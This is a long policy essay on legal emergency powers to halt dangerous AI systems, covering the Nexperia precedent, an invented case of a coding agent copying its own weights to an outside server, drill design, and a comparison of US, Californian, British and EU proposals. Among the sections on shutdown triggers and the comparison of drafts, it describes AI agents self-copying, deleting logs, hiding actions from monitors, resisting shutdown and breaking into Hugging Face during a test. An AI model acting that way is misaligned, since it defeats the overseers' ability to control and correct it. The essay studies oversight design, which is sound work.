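After the Fable order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The easiest part of such a process is publishing the order. Within 24 hours, the government could announce which system it has stopped, under which law and for what kind of danger. This would not slow the halt, and it would make a quiet deal between officials and a developer much harder.

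Publishing every detail of an order immediately could teach attackers how to repeat a jailbreak or warn the people controlling an agent. Under the investment law, British ministers have to publish notice of a final order but not of an interim one. For AI, a judge could let officials withhold technical details until the developer has fixed the fault. Officials should rarely be able to hide the order's existence, because customers will notice that the system is offline.

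Compensation is the hardest element to get right. A private company that obtains a restraining order usually has to post security to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong, but the US government does not have to. If each day offline costs a developer $50 million, a mistaken five-day order costs it $250 million.

Officials who fear a large compensation bill may hesitate in a real emergency. Paying compensation from a central fund would help, because the official's own agency would lose nothing. The law could also set compensation at a fixed daily amount for an honest mistake and at the full loss when an official had no credible evidence. A developer would then get something for a false alarm, and officials who acted reasonably would not appear to have done wrong.

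### What happened at Nexperia

In 2025 the Dutch government used something close to a provisional order against Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, economy minister Vincent Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. He told parliament in a letter, the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), that Nexperia's chief executive had improperly moved production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own.

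The Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs gave himself the power to block or reverse harmful company decisions for up to a year, while normal production continued, according to the government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). He took no shares in the company. The law is much looser than the order because it contains no criteria for using these powers, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out. The government also kept the order secret until others revealed it 12 days later.

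A court soon intervened as well. On October 1, some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to suspend the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The judges agreed within hours, without hearing Zhang or Wingtech, which they had never done before, according to Hennis (2025), in *Nexperia*. They wanted to freeze the situation until a proper hearing a few days later. They then found reasons to doubt the company's management, including €200 million of orders for products Nexperia did not need, which Zhang had told it to place with a company he controlled. The judges kept Zhang suspended, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator.

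The order caused damage the minister could not control. On October 4, China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, which cut and package chips the company makes in Europe. Some of Nexperia's customers had to stop production, as Karremans acknowledged in his second letter of the same title, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Honda and other carmakers halted some production, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. An AI developer with data centres in several countries could face similar retaliation, and a well-drafted national law would not prevent it.

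Karremans suspended the order on November 19, after 50 days. He said that China was approving exports again, that the suspension would help negotiations and that Nexperia showed no sign of repeating the conduct. The company still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a Volt party member accepted that the government had to act but criticised the messy way it had done so, comparing the minister to someone driving at full speed without updating the navigation.

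The court's measures have lasted far longer. On February 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept the measures in place until it decides they are no longer needed. Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its majority vote, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. On November 11, the court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business and allowed the court-appointed officials to look for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that the company plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no effect in China. A Chinese court has meanwhile frozen about 2.14 billion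 yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company.

So measures that began as a freeze of a few days were still in force 13 months later. They may be justified, since the judges found real problems at the company, but they show why a provisional order needs an end date even when a court supervises it. In its February ruling, the court also stated that it was not deciding whether the minister was right to intervene. A court can spend months on a company without reviewing the emergency order that preceded its own measures, unless the law requires that review.

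Wingtech has threatened to claim up to $8 billion from the Dutch state, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. A threat that large shows why drafters should settle the compensation rules before anyone uses the power.

### An invented AI case from hour 0 to day 30

Suppose a developer called Alder sells a chatbot and a coding agent. An official signs an order stating that the agent has copied its own weights to a server outside the company. The evidence is a network log of a very large transfer at 2 am. The order suspends the coding agent and blocks outgoing transfers, but leaves the chatbot running.

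In the genuine version, nobody at Alder authorised the transfer. In the pretext version, the transfer was a scheduled backup, and the official, who knows this, wants to force Alder to accept a government contract it has refused.

| Time | Genuine danger | Pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The official signs the order | The official signs the same order |
| Hour 1 | Alder suspends the agent and preserves its logs | Alder does the same |
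| Hour 6 | Alder sends the court fingerprints of the weights and logs | Alder does the same |
| Day 1 | Officials publish the order; a cloud company recognises the transfer and finds a second copy | Officials publish the order; Alder's backup provider recognises the transfer |
| Day 2 | The government files Alder's logs and the cloud company's records | The government files one log and a memo that calls the transfer self-copying |
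| Day 5 | The records show that the agent used a stolen password, and the judge continues the order | Alder produces a backup contract and a schedule written months earlier, and the judge ends the order |
| Day 14 | In independent tests the agent copies itself in 9 of 50 runs, and the judge extends the order | The official tries to issue a new order based on the same log, and the judge blocks it |
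| Day 30 | Alder has fixed the fault, 200 new runs show no copying, and the agent returns with extra monitoring | The court awards Alder $10 million for five days of lost sales at $2 million a day |

The pretext passes the first test because the log is real, and at hour 0 it looks like credible evidence in both versions. It fails on day 5, when the official has to prove that the agent made the copy. By then Alder has seen the evidence, and a backup provider that the official does not control has confirmed what the transfer was. If the order had claimed only that Alder's technology "posed a serious risk", Alder could not have disproved that claim with a backup contract.

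The official has still kept the agent offline for five days. That would be enough to ruin a product launch on day 3, and the $10 million might arrive too late for a company short of cash. But Alder has less reason to accept the contract, because the hearing will happen either way.

A cleverer official would wait for a real but minor fault. If the agent had copied one harmless file without permission, the evidence might hold up at the hearing even though the official acted because of the contract. The judge could narrow the order to fit the fault, but probably couldn't establish why the official issued it.

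In the genuine case, if the agent had deleted Alder's logs and the cloud company had kept none, the honest official would have no more evidence on day 5 than the dishonest one. The judge might then end the order while two copies were still running. Keeping the block on outgoing transfers for a few more days would be a reasonable compromise, though it would not stop copies already outside the company.

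### What a drill should time

People can fail to use a power even when it is clear and easy to use. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

A drill for an AI emergency should start with an ordinary-looking report, preferably at night or on a weekend, and measure how long people take to do each of these things:

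- get the report to an official who can sign an order
- identify the system and whoever controls it
- write the finding and choose a measure
- reach someone at the developer who can carry out the order
- stop the system and confirm that no copy is still running
- preserve the evidence and send the fingerprints to the court
- find a judge and an independent expert who can examine the evidence
- bring the system back safely after the order ends.

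Drills could aim to beat the response times in the summer's incidents. After the July alert, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping its test, and an Australian agency left OpenAI's email unread for almost 36 hours. A drill will usually go faster than a real emergency because the staff expect something to happen, so the organisers should sometimes give no warning. They could also make the usual contact at the developer unavailable.

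Some drills should contain a false alarm or a planted pretext. If every exercise ends in a shutdown, staff will learn that signing the order is the right answer. The organisers could give them a convincing memo with one altered log, and record whether anyone checks the log against another company's records. They should count a quick refusal to sign as a success.

Reviewing many orders together may reveal problems that a single case would not. Officials may be using the power too often if judges regularly end or narrow orders at the first hearing, if orders tend to follow contract disputes, or if the same developer keeps receiving them. Developers' promises also deserve attention, especially those unrelated to the stated danger.

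Underuse is harder to see. One sign is an incident where officials had a usable report before the harm but issued no order. Another is that officials keep using informal requests or ill-suited laws, as they did with GPT-5.6 and Fable, even once a proper emergency power exists. Repeated drills in which nobody feels senior enough to sign an order would also suggest that officials will hesitate in a real emergency.

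At first, there will be too few orders to conclude much from the numbers. If one order in ten were unjustified, there would be only about a 34% chance that the first four included at least one. An inspector general or similar watchdog would learn more by reading every order in full, along with a sample of the serious reports that did not lead to an order.

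## How current AI shutdown proposals balance speed and abuse

Two American drafts would create an emergency power written for AI: the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress and a set of recommendations in California. Britain has a proposed amendment with the same aim, and the European Union already has a slower power to take a model off its market. Eight questions help in judging any of them:

- What must have happened, or be about to happen, before officials can act?
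- How strong must the evidence be?
- Who decides?
- How soon must the developer obey?
- Does a challenge suspend the order?
- Who reviews the order, and by when?
- When does the order end?
- What does a wrongful order cost the government?

A useful test is the hypothetical case of Alder, a developer whose coding agent seems to have copied itself to an outside server. A good proposal would let officials stop the agent quickly if it really had copied itself, and would quickly release Alder from the shutdown if an official had misrepresented a routine backup as an escape.

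### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill, H.R. 9917, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, which might be quick, but would not need their agreement.

Before issuing an order, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident has occurred". The text posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu lists four kinds of incident:

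- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

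Because of the past tense, the secretary cannot act on a danger alone. If tests showed that a model could help attackers disable a power grid, and criminals had just found a way around its safeguards, the secretary would still have to wait for the model to do something on the list. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in a clause about the tools developers should maintain. Supporters have described a wider power than the text provides. Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

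The loss-of-control category partly closes this gap because it requires no harm. An agent that has disabled its monitor or gained access to its own weights has already caused a covered incident, even if the disaster is still days away. But this category is also easy to abuse. Its examples, which are not a complete list, include a system disobeying its operator in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill does not define. Models stray from their instructions often enough that a secretary with a grudge could usually find a qualifying incident soon.

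### Two cases the bill was supposed to solve

Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face intrusion and the Fable 5 order. It fits neither case well.

The bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that the break-in is still covered, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could reply that the test was still running and that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the legal dispute could easily last longer than the break-in did.

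The posted draft is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, which helps explain the poor fit. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed this to the public, but whoever wrote the draft could not have had OpenAI's role in mind.

Officials feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The bill does not count weak safeguards as a covered incident, so the secretary would have had to stretch the loss-of-control category to use it.

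The bill's size limits could also have excluded Fable, because the bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a particular model, Fable, which came out in June 2026, would not have qualified that year because it had earned nothing in 2025. A court might instead count revenue from all the developer's large models, and the secretary could clarify the definition by rule. It would be much better to settle this before an emergency.

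The revenue limit has a clearer effect on smaller firms. The Brown University white paper describes a mid-sized firm that ran a dangerous agent on rented machines. That firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it, and an order to the model's original developer would not stop the agent.

### From the order to the courtroom

The bill sets no standard of proof. A court would probably apply the usual test for American regulators' decisions, which is whether the decision was arbitrary. The case would go to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic after asking only whether the decision was reasonable. That case involved a different statute, but it suggests the secretary could win with fairly weak evidence.

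An order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could go as far as a full shutdown. The developer would have to preserve the weights and telemetry, notify users and confirm that it had obeyed, and officials could then inspect its premises. Requiring developers to preserve evidence improves on most existing AI law. Notifying users would also make it hard to keep an order secret, as Commerce tried to do with its letter about Fable. But the secretary would not have to show the developer the evidence behind the order, and the secretary's required report to Congress has no deadline.

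The developer must preserve evidence, notify users and confirm the shutdown "as soon as practicable", but the bill sets no deadline in hours for the shutdown itself. Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the developer corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Under a literal reading, a developer whose off switch fails in an emergency would have a month to repair it without breaking the law. The drafters probably had minor faults in mind, but they made no exception for emergency orders.

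The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day. A developer that would lose $50 million a day by going offline could save money by paying the fine, although the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order. Adam Thierer, the critic from the R Street Institute, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately. Congress could easily fix these loopholes, but his doubt extends beyond them.

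A developer that wants to challenge an order has 48 hours to petition the secretary who issued it, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary has not answered after five days, the petition counts as refused, so a developer that files at the last minute could wait a week without being given reasons. The developer also has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit for a review, but the court has no deadline for its ruling. The judges could probably suspend an order while they considered it, because the bill does not remove their usual power to do so. Anthropic asked the same court to pause its designation in April 2026 and lost.

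In the pretext version of the Alder case, the company would send the secretary its backup contract, and the secretary could ignore it. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's designation 206 days after Hegseth made it. If Alder's agent stayed offline that long, the company would lose $412 million in sales, at $2 million a day, and the bill provides no compensation. The court might rule faster when a company's main product is offline, but most developers would still give in to the official's demands long before a ruling.

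Nothing in the bill would end the order in the meantime. The order would have no expiry date. The secretary would not have to lift it once the danger had passed, and could issue a second order on the same facts.

### The sponsors' case and the bill's prospects

The sponsors can fairly say the bill improves on current practice. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. Under the bill, a judge could at least ask whether one of four listed events had happened, whereas no such list existed in June 2026.

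Other arguments for the bill support making developers install shutdown controls, but they don't show that a cabinet secretary should be able to use them without involving a court. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects developers that can stop their agents to win more customers. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down.

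The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, since he joins the leadership of a Democratic House in January.

### California's emergency shutdown power

Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 18. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations have no legal force, so the legislature would have to turn them into a bill. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law",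 according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

California's proposal would let state officials halt a model that posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm or a serious risk of loss of human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They could therefore act earlier than under the federal bill, which requires a listed event to have happened first.

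California's proposed shutdown power would give the developer the first chance to contain a system that has gone wrong. It would apply when the company refuses to do so, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds cases in which the company is unable to act.

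This condition strongly protects against pretexts, because Alder could avoid an order by pausing the agent itself, and the official would have no obvious way to demand a government contract in return. But it could also delay an honest official. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its test, though it was not refusing anything. An official watching a similar response would have to guess whether the company was failing to act or just slow. The legislature could set a time after which officials may step in.

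It is unclear how much proof the state would need. UA.News, relaying Anadolu Agency, reports that the state would need "compelling evidence". Jefferson Public Radio describes a power over systems that officials "deem dangerous", which sounds far looser, and the governor's summary refers to an emergency without giving any standard. "Compelling evidence" isn't one of the usual American standards of proof, though judges might treat it as similar to clear and convincing evidence.

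The difference would matter in a case like the earlier one, where an agent contacted an outside server in six of 40 test runs. Nobody could show from those logs that a catastrophe was highly probable, but it might be possible to show a serious risk of losing control, especially if the agent had deleted its records on purpose. So a court's reading of "serious risk" could matter as much as its reading of "compelling".

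Orders would take effect immediately and remain in force while a court reviewed them, but the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Alder could therefore go straight to a judge with its backup contract. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift a shutdown once the imminent danger had passed.

The emergency services office would investigate after every order, whether or not the developer sued. That would help in a case like Fable's, where a settlement ended the order before any court had examined it. But one part of the state would be investigating another, and the office could not overturn any order.

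Under California's plan, developers would also prepare to carry out an order by writing containment plans with their cloud providers, Al Bayan reports. These would cover how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would test the plans regularly, including checking whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The drafters accept that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, and they treat a complete shutdown as a last resort.

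Licensed auditors would have continuing access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings. In an emergency, officials could then use evidence from someone other than the developer or the official who wanted the order. However, auditors may not be fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The state could assign the auditors itself, but an official planning to abuse the power could then choose a cooperative one.

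Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, had expected the kill-switch section to be silly but was "pleasantly surprised". He noted that the recommendations leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, urged the governor to call a special session or use existing authorities instead of waiting. A special session seems safer, because California would then use a power that legislators had debated.

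The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would in its original form bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in third-party audits and incident reporting. As a result, California might keep the authority to stop a model but lose much of the evidence it would need to decide when to use it. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that no bill text had followed.

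### Anthropic's proposal to go to court first

In an October letter to Newsom, Anthropic proposed that the state ask a judge before stopping a model. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* that independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general. If the attorney general found that a catastrophe could be close, they could seek a court order to block the model's release, stop the company from using it internally or halt further work on it.

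Anthropic's position is understandable, since the company had lost two models to an unreviewed order four months earlier. Its approach works very well when an evaluator finds before release that a model is too dangerous, because the company can usually wait a few days for a hearing, and the court can also restrict internal use, which the federal bill might not cover. During a live attack, however, the agents would keep running while the attorney general sought a court order.

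Prior review by a judge would have some value even when the attorney general acts honestly. The week Newsom released the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. If he had also asked to halt an OpenAI model that week, people would have wondered whether he was trying to help his lawsuit. A judge's approval would have reduced that suspicion.

Anthropic agrees that every leading developer should be able to shut down its models quickly, but argues that a law focused only on shutdowns could give a false sense of security. It prefers narrower steps, such as turning off one agent or cutting off one customer's access. In its own letter five days later, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors, but not court orders to block risky models.

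### Powers in Britain and the European Union

A proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers close data centres as well as AI systems, which would help if a developer ignored their order. But a data centre may also hold the records of a hospital that has nothing to do with the dangerous model.

A data centre can reopen once it has protections and monitoring in place, which gives its operator a way to end the order that few stop laws provide. But an unhelpful minister could keep the centre closed by repeatedly finding the protections inadequate. If an operator's High Court challenge worked like ordinary judicial review, the judge would mainly consider whether the minister had acted lawfully and rationally, and the shutdown would continue unless the judge suspended it.

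Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which is already law, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce the model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally "requests", but a provider that ignores one can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act sets a clearer test for requesting risk reduction than for the harsher step of restricting or withdrawing a model. The Commission can request risk reduction if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Article 93 requires only that restricting or withdrawing the model be "necessary and appropriate". General EU law still requires the Commission to act proportionately and give reasons, so it has less freedom than the wording suggests.

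The EU act also borrows a procedure from product-safety law. A provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can sue in the EU's General Court, though suing does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it. The measure has no fixed end date. A wrongly restricted provider can seek damages, but must prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, which is difficult.

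The main limitation of these powers is that they cover only the European market. Withdrawing a model from sale in Europe would not stop agents already running on American servers. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so an unreleased model that escaped during testing could fall outside the power. The US federal bill has a similar gap, even though it is a shutdown law and the EU act is mostly product regulation.

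### How the drafts answer their critics

Klaassen and Frazier complained in Lawfare that kill-switch proposals leave unclear who may use the switch, what it would turn off and when. H.R. 9917 gives the power to one named secretary. It is reasonably clear about what the secretary may turn off, although the list of possible measures is open-ended. Because of the loss-of-control category, it remains largely unclear when the secretary may act. California's summary refers to "the state", so its legislators still have to choose an official.

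Cato's reforms concern state emergency laws, but parts could apply here. California's auditors could check a developer's internal warnings, providing the kind of independent review Cato wants. Cato would also require an early vote by legislators to continue an emergency, which neither American draft includes. H.R. 9917 requires only a report to Congress, which the secretary could send after the order has ended.

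The lack of a vote is not a serious fault, because a vote is a poor way to decide whether one company's agent copied a file. It is much more serious that nobody outside the executive has to approve the order by any deadline. Lieu and Moran offer proportionate measures and eventual court review as protection, but neither would help a developer that has to settle in the second week.

The federal bill partly addresses the Atlantic Council's complaint about unpublished criteria, because it would put its triggers in a public statute. California would go further if its emergency services office published the guidance it is supposed to update after each order. Developers could then see how officials had interpreted the law.

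| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Anthropic's proposal | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred outside testing | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control, if the company fails to act | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm | A restriction is necessary and appropriate |
| Proof | No standard | Reportedly "compelling evidence" | Left to the court | No separate standard for a restriction |
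| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | A court, at the attorney general's request | European Commission |
| When it binds | No fixed deadline for the halt | Immediately | When the judge rules | Normally after at least ten working days; sooner if urgent |
| Does a challenge suspend it? | A petition does not; a court probably could | Only if a judge grants an injunction | The review comes first | Only if a court orders it |
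| Review | The same secretary within five days, then the D.C. Circuit with no deadline | A court, while the order is in force | A court, before the order | The Commission promptly in urgent cases; the General Court if the provider sues |
| End | No date | When the imminent danger has passed | Left to the court | No date |
| Compensation | None | None reported | None reported | Only for a sufficiently serious breach of EU law |

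### The smallest amendment that would help each draft

H.R. 9917 most needs a provision ending every order after 14 days unless a federal court extends it. The secretary would then have to bring evidence to a judge and could no longer keep an order in force by ignoring the developer's petition. In the pretext version of the Alder case, the loss would fall from $412 million to at most $28 million, provided the judge recognized the memo as a pretext. If the court were slow, the order could expire and a dangerous model could return, so the judge should be able to extend the order for a few days while finishing the review. Congress should also cover imminent dangers and tests that affect the outside world, but expanding the grounds for an order before adding an end date would make the power easier to abuse.

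California's legislators could keep the demanding standard for long orders and let officials impose a five-day halt on credible evidence of a specific dangerous act, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server. Officials could then respond to an early warning without proving that a catastrophe was coming. Some halts would turn out to be false alarms, but the developer would lose days instead of months.

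The most useful change to the British amendment would be to give ministers five working days to decide whether a data centre's new protections are good enough. If they gave no answer in that time, the closure would lapse. If they still saw a danger, they could keep the data centre closed by explaining what was missing.

The EU could add a power to suspend a model's operation for up to 14 days, including a model still in testing if it has affected computers outside the company. Most of the other procedures for urgent cases already exist. The Commission's influence over developers outside Europe would still depend on whether they had staff, servers or customers in Europe that they did not want to lose.

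Anthropic's proposal would work in a fast-moving emergency if the attorney general could halt a model for 48 hours while asking the court for a longer order. An attorney general could misuse those two days, particularly against a company the state is already suing. But the halt would expire without the developer having to prove anything, and the court would already have the application.
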